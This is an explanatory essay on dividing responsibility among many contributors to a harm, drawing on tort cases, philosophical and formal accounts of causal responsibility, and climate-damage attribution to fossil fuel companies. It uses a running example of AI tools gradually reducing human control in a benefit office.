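Sebok gives the example of a basketball player with a five-year contract worth $1 million a year. A careless cyclist ends the player's career, and a year later, just before the trial, a careless doctor does something that would have ended it anyway. Under the draft, the cyclist owes $5 million. If a disease had had the same effect instead, the cyclist would owe $1 million. Sebok can't see why the amount the cyclist owes should depend on whether the second cause was a careless doctor or a disease.

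The draft in effect uses a baseline that includes later diseases and leaves out later wrongdoing, partly because the player would otherwise get too little. If the cyclist could point to the doctor, and the doctor could point out that the player's career was already over, nobody would pay for the last four years. But the distinction would produce odd results in the benefit office. A negligent vendor would owe less if the caseworkers were about to retire than if a second negligent vendor was about to make them useless. And if all ten vendors had sold careful, lawful products, there would be no wrongful conduct to remove and nobody would owe anything.

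### Dividing the damages

Finding that ten parties caused a harm doesn't settle how much each should pay. Some injuries can be divided among their causes. The UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) gives the example of asbestosis, a lung disease that gets worse with each exposure to asbestos. Courts can make each employer pay for roughly the part of the disease that its own dust caused, as an assessor could in the equal-steps example. Mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos also causes, is indivisible because a worker either has it or doesn't, although more dust makes getting it more likely.

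Often nobody can tell whose product or dust caused the harm. This problem differs from the merged fires, where everyone may know exactly what happened, but the courts' solutions are useful for both because they divide one harm among many contributors.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered injuries from DES, a drug that pregnant women had taken to prevent miscarriage and that later harmed some of their daughters. At least 200 companies had made it from the same formula. The daughters could not identify which company had made their mothers' pills, so they could not meet the but-for test against any one company. The court let them sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug, and held each liable for damages in proportion to its market share unless it could show that it had not made the pills.

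A company may then pay a woman it never harmed, but its total payments should roughly match the harm it caused. Suppose DES injured 1,000 women, each with a loss of $1 million, and a company had 10% of the market. It probably harmed about 100 of them, and compensating those 100 in full would cost it $100 million, the same as paying 10% of each of the 1,000 claims.

Justice Frank Richardson dissented. He objected that a company with a small market share could be liable even though it had very likely played no part in the plaintiff's injury. He also feared that the few companies within reach of California's courts would pay for the others. The first objection is accurate for each case taken alone, and it will convince someone who thinks a lawsuit should right a wrong between two particular people. It is a much weaker objection to what the company pays across all cases.

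British judges divided liability by risk instead of sales. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered workers who had developed mesothelioma after breathing asbestos dust at several jobs. Scientists could not determine which employer's dust had caused the disease, so the judges made an exception to the but-for test and let a worker sue any employer that had wrongfully and materially increased the risk.

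In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords then had to decide how much such an employer owed. One of the workers in the case, Mr Patterson, had been exposed to asbestos by four employers. Two of them, which accounted for 83.22% of his exposure time, were insolvent, and so were their insurers. CMS's *House of Lords judgment on proportionate damages for asbestos claims* reports that the judges decided by four to one that each employer should pay only in proportion to its contribution. If the judges measured contribution by time alone, his family would receive £16,780 of a £100,000 loss.

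Parliament changed this the same year in section 3 of the Compensation Act. Each responsible employer is now liable for the full amount in mesothelioma cases and can try to recover part of it from the others. Patterson's family would receive the whole £100,000, and the two solvent employers would cover the insolvent employers' shares.

*Sienkiewicz* shows how far this rule extends. Enid Costello's employer had raised her asbestos exposure 18% above the level from the general environment. The employer argued that it should be liable only if it had more than doubled her exposure, since otherwise the environment was the more likely cause. The court rejected this argument, and the employer had to pay damages for the whole disease although it was responsible for only about 15% of the dust (18 parts in 118).

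If nine of the benefit office's ten vendors had gone out of business, the remaining vendor would pay 10% of the damages under the *Barker* rule and 100% under Parliament's. Parliament's rule protects claimants better, but it would make a small vendor's liability depend on the finances of companies it may never have heard of.

### Degrees of responsibility

Computer scientists have tried to measure responsibility more finely than yes or no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the intuition that a voter is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. In their definition, an act that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. For a cause, the degree is

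1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this act. After a 6–5 vote, every winning vote is already decisive, so k = 0 and each voter's degree is 1. After an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch before one vote decided the result, so k = 5 and the degree is 1/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) adds that after a 1001–0 vote it is 1/501.

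Applied to the threshold example, the definition gives these results:

| Tools in the office | Leave-one-out loss, each tool | Degree of responsibility, each tool | Tools the office must withdraw to regain control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | None lost |
| 6 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/5 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 | 1/95 | 95 |

The degrees add up to 6 with six tools and to 2 with ten, so a court that used them as shares of the damage would collect far too much. They also fall as more vendors join, so a tool in an office with a hundred appears to have almost no responsibility. But the inverse of the degree is the number of tools the office must withdraw to recover, as the last two columns show. A low degree therefore means the loss will be hard to reverse, which is a reason to worry more about the loss.

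The definition counts changes, regardless of their size. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* describes two voters on the winning side, one who controls 1,000 votes and one who controls a single vote. If the first voter could have split the 1,000 votes evenly, that one change would have made the single vote decisive, so the second voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Harriet's degree of responsibility would not be small under this measure.

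Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect given what it knows. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) illustrates this with a firing squad of ten, in which one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who fired the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

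This helps with the complaint that a contract can become unlawful because of what strangers do. Suppose a vendor sells a tool to the office and thinks the office is equally likely to end up with six tools or to stop at four. Its blame is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, whatever the office goes on to buy. But a vendor can lower its blame by not finding out how many tools the office is likely to have, unless the assessor uses what the vendor should have known.

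### Harmless torturers

Philosophers have asked whether an act can be wrong if it makes no difference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns the dial on one victim's pain machine a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but after a thousand turns the pain is severe. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's dial once. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

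Parfit thought that pain could get worse by an amount too small to notice, in which case each torturer does a thousand tiny harms. For people who disagree, he also argued that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He said the same about two people who shoot someone at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed the victim.

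Parfit kept bystanders out of the set by limiting it to the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. In the two-shooter case, this group is both shooters. In the threshold example, withdrawing any five of the ten tools would restore control, so there are 252 such groups and no reason to pick one of them. A natural fix is to count a tool if it belongs to any such group, which includes all ten and again excludes the letterhead printer.

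The claim does not explain why any particular torturer should stop. If 999 others will press their buttons regardless, a torturer who refuses spares nobody any pain they could notice. Shelly Kagan tried to give a reason in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), without appealing to sets. In one of his examples, a butcher sells chickens one at a time but orders them 25 at a time. Most purchases change nothing, but every twenty-fifth triggers a new order. A customer who doesn't know which purchase theirs is has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, so the expected harm is the suffering of one chicken.

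Suppose a vendor to the benefit office knows that the sixth of the ten tools removes all control, but doesn't know where in the order its own tool will come. Its tool has a 1 in 10 chance of being sixth, so the expected loss is 10 points, which equals the tool's Shapley share.

Kagan argued that the torturers' case works the same way. If no turn of the dial changed how a victim felt, a thousand turns could not change it either. So at least one turn must make a difference, and each torturer risks being the one who makes it.

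Julia Nefsky disputed this in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011). Kagan's reasoning resembles an old puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something that isn't a heap, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. It doesn't follow that one particular grain made the difference. Pain might similarly become severe without any single turn making it severe, in which case there is no threshold for a torturer to risk crossing. Human control may be like this too. A claimant may lose their say through a series of form letters without losing it at any particular one.

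In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky suggested that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome doesn't depend on it. Roughly, an act helps if, at the time, the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. By this standard, the office's fifth tool helps to remove control even if buyers are already lined up for several more, but a tool that arrives after control has gone does not.

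Mark Budolfson accepts thresholds but rejects Kagan's arithmetic. In *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response* (2019), he argues that the expected effect of one purchase can be far smaller than the average effect, because real supply chains contain waste and slack that absorb small changes. If a butcher's monthly sales always fall between 1,005 and 1,020, and the order changes only at multiples of 25, one customer has no chance of changing the order.

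The expected loss from adding a tool depends on what people know about the threshold, the number of tools at which control is lost. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to twenty. The tenth tool then has a 1 in 20 chance of removing control, and an expected loss of 5 points. If the office learns that the threshold is at least fifteen, the tenth tool's expected loss is zero, as Budolfson would say. If it learns that the threshold is six, the expected loss is also zero, because control has already gone. Kagan's argument is therefore strongest while nobody knows where the threshold lies, which fairly describes most institutions that use AI today. Once the harm is certain to happen anyway, his argument gives a vendor no reason for restraint, and only something like Parfit's claim about sets can provide one.

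### Harm and the default

These arguments assume that everyone can recognise a harm. In two papers from 2022, researchers tried to define harm precisely enough for a machine to calculate it, and both definitions required choosing a baseline.

In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Jonathan Richens and colleagues compare an action with a default action, such as giving a patient no treatment. The harm is how much better off the person would have been under the default, or zero if they would not have been better off. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80 patients in 100 survive, so survival rates alone don't show which does more harm. The first drug never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment, but the second kills 20 patients in 100, of whom about 10 would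 have lived without it.

If the default action is not buying the tool, this definition has the same problem as the but-for test in the benefit office case, because it assigns zero harm to each of the ten purchases.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, uses a default outcome instead. An event harms someone if it caused their actual outcome rather than a better one, and the actual outcome is worse than the default. The second condition separates harming people from failing to benefit them. Someone who decides not to give a friend a bicycle causes the friend to be worse off but does not harm them, because the friend was not owed a bicycle and having none is the default.

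An event in this definition can consist of several acts. In the threshold example, any five of the ten purchases together caused the loss, since the office would have kept control without them. If the default is above 0 points, those five purchases together harmed people, although no single one did.

*Counterfactual harm* objects that the definition counts some harmless actions as harmful. Suppose a firefighter carries a man out of a burning house by the slower of two staircases, and the man is burned on the way. Under the definition, the firefighter harmed him, because taking the slower staircase caused him to be burned instead of unhurt, and being burned is worse than the default of good health. If the default is instead an action, doing nothing, the firefighter did no harm, because the man would have died. People who defend the firefighter will prefer that answer, but it depends on choosing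 inaction as the default. If the default were what a competent firefighter does, taking the slower staircase would count as a harm again.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern say that the verdict depends heavily on the default, but their formal definition takes the default as given, so somebody has to supply it. In the equal-steps example, ten tools have reduced control from 100 points to 70. If the default is 100, every tool harmed people, because each left control lower than it would otherwise have been and the final level is below the default. The same is true if a legislature has set the default at 80, though an office that stopped at six tools would have harmed nobody, because control would still be at 82. If the default is 70, none of the ten tools did harm.

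A vendor would prefer the lowest of these figures, and a claimant who remembers the old office would probably ask for the highest. A legislature can settle this in advance, as Congress did for air pollution. If nobody does, judges and auditors are likely to use whatever is normal as the baseline, which is risky when a loss happens everywhere at once. If most benefit offices have ten tools, 70 points is normal, and a claimant in any of them has the usual amount of control for someone in their position.

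## Climate damage and the single emitter

Climate change resembles the loss of control in the benefit office. Many contributors cause it together, and almost any one of them can say the world would be about as warm without its emissions. But scientists can measure climate change far better than anyone can measure human control. They have records of who sold the coal, oil and gas, and can simulate the climate without the emissions from any one seller's fuel.

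In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, Callahan and Mankin (2025) used such simulations to estimate how much income the world lost between 1991 and 2020 because emissions from 111 fossil fuel companies made extreme heat worse. They counted emissions from both producing and burning each company's fuel, even though customers did most of the burning.

### From emissions to lost income

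The calculation compares two histories of the world. One includes all human emissions, and the other leaves out a single company's carbon dioxide and methane. This leave-one-out baseline corresponds to the but-for test in tort law. Callahan and Mankin took both histories through three steps:

1. They used a simple climate model called FaIR to turn emissions into global temperatures. They ran it 1,001 times with different settings to cover the uncertainty about how the climate responds.
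2. They estimated the temperature of the five hottest days of each year in each state or province, using the relation between global and local temperatures in 80 runs of larger climate models.
3. They turned heat into lost income, using a statistical relation between the two from 1979 to 2016. In tropical regions, growth falls by more than 1 percentage point for each extra degree on those five days. In temperate regions the effect is modest. Economies recover the lost growth within two or three years, and the calculation allows for this.

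The difference in income between the two histories is the company's damage. These are the results in trillions of 2020 dollars:

| | Loss, 1991–2020 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | 2.05 | 0.85–3.64 |
| Gazprom | 2.00 | 0.83–3.55 |
| Chevron | 1.98 | 0.79–3.57 |
| ExxonMobil | 1.91 | 0.77–3.43 |
| BP | 1.45 | 0.59–2.60 |
| All 111 companies | 28 | 12–49 |

Chevron's emissions account for about 0.025 °C of the more than 1 °C of warming by 2020. Nobody would notice a difference that small, just as Parfit's victims didn't notice one turn of the dial, but over thirty years it cost the world economy about $2 trillion.

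The top of each range is more than four times the bottom, although even the 99% ranges for the five largest companies exclude zero. Much of the uncertainty affects all companies alike. If heat hurts economies more than Callahan and Mankin think, every company's figure goes up. The companies' relative shares are therefore probably more reliable than the amounts. Estimates for single events are less certain. Chevron's effect on Russia through the 2010 heatwave could be between a gain of $1 billion and a loss of $7.7 billion.

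The losses attributed to each of the five companies add up to $9.4 trillion, and removing all five at once reduces losses by about $9 trillion. Each further percentage point of the world's emissions since 1850 adds about $834 billion in losses, however many points came before it. Heat damage is therefore close to the equal-steps example, so the leave-one-out baseline works well here, though it may not work for other harms.

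The $28 trillion comes from a comparison that removes the heat caused by fossil fuels but keeps the prosperity they made possible, so it doesn't measure how much richer the world would be if nobody had sold them. Callahan and Mankin did not estimate the fuels' benefits. They argue that the companies have already been paid for those benefits, and that a drug's usefulness doesn't excuse a manufacturer who fails to warn of its side effects.

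### Start and end dates

An assessor also has to decide which years' emissions to count. For a company or country responsible for 5% of global emissions, Callahan and Mankin give three answers:

| Emissions counted from | Loss, 1991–2020 (trillions) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 | $4.2 | 1.7–7.5 |
| 1977 | $3.3 | 1.4–5.8 |
| 1990 | $2.5 | 1.05–4.47 |

ExxonMobil's first reported successful projection of global warming dates from 1977, and scientists reached a consensus on climate change around 1990. If the count starts in 1990, earlier emissions are part of the baseline and no emitter is held responsible for them, much as a clean-air permit doesn't count pollution from before its baseline date. In *Quantifying climate loss and damage consistent with a social cost of carbon*, Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2026) also use 1990 as their main start year for countries. They note that many legal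 systems don't hold people liable for harm they didn't know they were causing.

The start year also changes how the emitters compare with each other. *National attribution of historical climate damages* (Callahan and Mankin, 2022) makes similar estimates for countries, and a later start year favours those that industrialised early. When the start moves from 1990 back to 1960, the damage attributed to many European countries rises more than fivefold, while the figures for developing countries rise only modestly.

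The end date can matter even more. Burke and colleagues attribute $3 trillion of damage by 2020 to Saudi Aramco's emissions from 1988 to 2015, according to the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Study links past emissions to trillions in future economic damages*. If those emissions stay in the air, the damage could reach $64 trillion by 2100. Such totals also depend on the discount rate. A higher rate makes future damage count for less but past damage count for more, because past harm is treated as a debt that accrues interest.

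### Removing a company last or adding it first

Income losses from heat grow almost linearly with emissions, but the probability of a particular heatwave doesn't. In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) studied 213 heatwaves from 2000 to 2023 and 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement. In their model, a heatwave's temperature rises in proportion to global warming, so the producers' contributions in degrees add up. The heatwave's probability can rise much faster, so each producer's contribution to that probability depends on how much the others have already warmed the world.

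They therefore calculated each producer's effect on the probability in two ways. Let P(W) be the probability of the heatwave when the world has warmed by W degrees. Let w be the part of that warming due to one producer, and M the part due to all 180. The effect of removing the producer last is

P(W) − P(W − w),

and the effect of adding it first is

P(W − M + w) − P(W − M).

The second formula comes close to the stand-alone baseline, but it starts from a world already warmed by other sources, such as farming and land clearing. Those sources had caused about 0.63 °C of the 1.30 °C of warming by 2023.

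Suppose there are five equal producers. Without any of them, a heatwave has a 1% chance of happening each year, and each producer doubles that chance. With all five, the chance is 32%, an increase of 31 percentage points.

| Method | Each producer's share | Sum of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Removed last | 16 | 80 |
| Added first | 1 | 5 |
| Average of the two | 8.5 | 42.5 |
| Shapley share | 6.2 | 31 |

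Quilcaille and colleagues used the average, which equals the Shapley share when there are only two producers. With more producers it is an approximation, and in this deliberately steep example it is more than a third too high. The team checked whether the shares for each real heatwave added up to its total probability, and dropped the only heatwave that failed, in Cyprus in 2022.

Their most striking result is that even the smallest producer made 16 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely. The multiple is so large because it compares a small present-day effect with a tiny preindustrial probability. Suppose a heatwave had a 1 in 100 million chance of occurring each year in preindustrial times and has a 2% chance now. If a small producer accounts for 0.02 percentage points of that 2%, its effect is 20,000 times the original probability, but without that producer the chance today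 would still be 1.98%.

Quilcaille and colleagues' formula measures such a producer's effect in a world that other emitters have already warmed. It therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the producer's emissions alone would have made these heatwaves possible. In a preindustrial climate, the same emissions would have made much less difference.

### Other reasons the shares may not add up

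Several steps between emissions and the damage they cause can be nonlinear. Oceans and forests absorb a smaller fraction of emissions as the total grows, extra warmth does more harm in places that are already hot, and lost economic growth compounds. A tonne of carbon emitted in 1960 may therefore do more or less damage than one emitted in 2010.

Burke and colleagues estimate the damage from one extra tonne of emissions in each year, given everything else that people emitted, and multiply it by the emitter's tonnes for that year. They use the same damage per tonne for every emitter in a given year, so the emitters' shares add up to a total. But if each extra tonne does more harm than the one before, that total can exceed the damage that would have been avoided if nobody had emitted anything.

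For global temperature, the choice of attribution method has a fairly small effect. Trudinger and Enting (2005), in *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change*, found that countries' shares typically differed by up to a few percent between methods, about a fifth of the range that came from other choices, such as the climate model and the gases counted. *Calculating historical contributions to climate change* treats the decision whether to include nonlinear effects as political.

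Small emitters can also disappear from the total because of a statistical test. In their 2022 paper, Callahan and Mankin counted only statistically significant damage, and just 32% of countries passed the test. They attributed $130 billion in losses to Pakistan, which emitted an average of 35 million tonnes of carbon a year, and none to Bolivia, which emitted 32 million. The 5% threshold for beer contracts has the same fault of treating similar contributors very differently. In 2025, Callahan and Mankin reported ranges instead, partly because significance tests require stronger evidence than the "more likely than not" standard used in many lawsuits.

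### If others would have sold the same fuel

An oil company can object that if it had left its oil in the ground, its rivals would have sold more. Callahan and Mankin hold the oil trade constant, so nobody replaces the missing fuel in their simulations. They don't say whether the company stopped producing or removed its emissions, and they describe the market effects of stopping as unpredictable.

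By a rough calculation, if rivals would have replaced 80% of Chevron's fuel, its leave-one-out loss would drop from $1.98 trillion to about $0.4 trillion. If they would have replaced all of it, the loss would be zero. Each of the 111 companies could make the same argument, and at 80% their separate losses would add up to $5.6 trillion out of $28 trillion. But the argument would not hold if they all stopped together, because most of the rivals expected to replace their fuel would have stopped too. AI companies that measure a new model against competitors' models face the same problem.

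Whether the objection applies in court depends on what the company did wrong, because the but-for test removes only the wrongful conduct. If the wrong was failing to capture its carbon, the company would still have sold its fuel without that wrong, and rivals would have had nothing to replace. If the wrong was failing to publish what it knew about warming in 1977, the court compares the actual world with one in which customers and governments learned of the danger earlier. That earlier knowledge could have had a larger or smaller effect than the company's own emissions.

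### What courts have decided

The Dutch government used a version of this argument when the Urgenda Foundation sued it for cutting emissions too slowly. In December 2019, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld an order to cut the country's emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. *The “Strongest” Climate Ruling Yet*, a commentary on the judgment, explains that each country is responsible for its own share and can't escape that responsibility by arguing that its share is small. The court reasoned that no reduction is negligible, because each one leaves more of the limited amount of carbon the world can still emit.

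Urgenda sought emissions cuts rather than compensation, so the judges did not have to calculate how much damage Dutch emissions had done. They could compare the country's emissions with a fixed-date baseline, their level in 1990, and with an internationally supported target.

A claim for money is harder. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, sued the German energy company RWE because melting glaciers were filling a lake above his home. RWE has never operated in Peru. Lliuya asked the company to pay a share of the cost of protecting his property equal to its share of global emissions. By the final ruling, that share was 0.38%, or roughly €17,000, as Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* reports.

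In 2016, a court in Essen dismissed the claim. According to the law firm Ashurst, the judges found no causation because the flood risk would remain even without RWE's emissions. They also thought that even a major emitter's contribution was too small to matter. This reasoning uses the leave-one-out baseline with an all-or-nothing test, under which nobody would be responsible for the flood. Wright's test, which counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some sufficient set, could have led to a different result.

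The appeal court in Hamm disagreed with Essen. In May 2025, it held that a polluter may have to pay for protective measures "in proportion to their share of the emissions" (quoted in SpaceDaily). But Lliuya lost, because the court's experts put the risk of a flood reaching his property at 1% over the next 30 years. His own expert had argued that thawing permafrost was weakening the rock, which raised the probability of a flood wave to 10% or even 20%. Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025) explains that the court did not think it had to include this factor. Because the claim failed on flood risk, the court never examined how much RWE had contributed.

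The Hamm court's rule is easy to apply, but an emitter's share can fall because others emit more, even though its own past emissions are as harmful as before. RWE's share was 0.47% when Lliuya first sued and later 0.38%. A percentage can also make a large harm look small. By Callahan and Mankin's figure of $834 billion per percentage point, 0.38% of emissions corresponds to roughly $320 billion in heat losses worldwide.

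In July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the highest court of the United Nations, gave an advisory opinion on what states owe each other over climate change. It accepted that the harm is cumulative, but found that scientists can quantify one state's contribution to global emissions. Slaughter and May's *ICJ advisory opinion on States’ climate-related obligations* notes that the court did not specify how to do this. To get compensation, a state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury it suffered. Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change* describes this standard as flexible enough for cumulative harm. A state can also be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters.

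One of the judges, Georg Nolte, cautioned that science cannot determine how wrongful a state's conduct was. Burke and colleagues make a similar point about their own figures, which measure damage but do not establish what anyone owes. Courts have so far accepted the principle more readily than they have awarded money. As of May 2025, no climate lawsuit anywhere had led to liability damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025).

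### Measuring carbon and measuring control

These calculations are possible partly because carbon dioxide mixes evenly in the air, so a tonne emitted in a given year has the same effect whoever emits it. Loss of human control has no common unit like the tonne. A fraud filter and a tool that books inspections take away different decisions, and the same filter takes away more control in an office where nobody remembers how to check its work. An assessor could count tools, but a vendor with 10% of the tools might be responsible for far more or far less than 10% of the loss.

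Climate researchers also have long records. Quilcaille and colleagues used company emissions data going back to 1854, and they could compare today's temperatures with those of 1850 to 1900. The US government's inventories of AI uses cover only a few recent years, and they don't measure control. Records of labour's share of income go back much further, but they measure only one kind of influence.

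The climate models have also passed tests against observations. Callahan and Mankin's version of FaIR puts average warming in the 2010s at 1.05 °C, close to the UN climate panel's best estimate of 1.07 °C. No model of how institutions lose control has passed a comparable test. Sahoo's simulation, for example, uses rates of decline that its author chose.

Even with a good unit, long records and a reliable model, the leave-one-out baseline would show no effect from any one tool in an office where ten tools do what six could do. Callahan and Mankin could rely on this baseline because they had checked that heat damage rises steadily with emissions, but nobody has done the same for how control falls as the number of AI systems grows.

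The step from heat to income is the closest guide to estimating how AI tools affect human control, because it is the only step that depends on how people and institutions respond. Callahan and Mankin had no physical law for this step, so they compared regions around the world that had hotter and cooler years at different times. Researchers could similarly compare benefit offices that adopted the same AI tools in different years, if somebody had measured what the staff could do before the first tool arrived.
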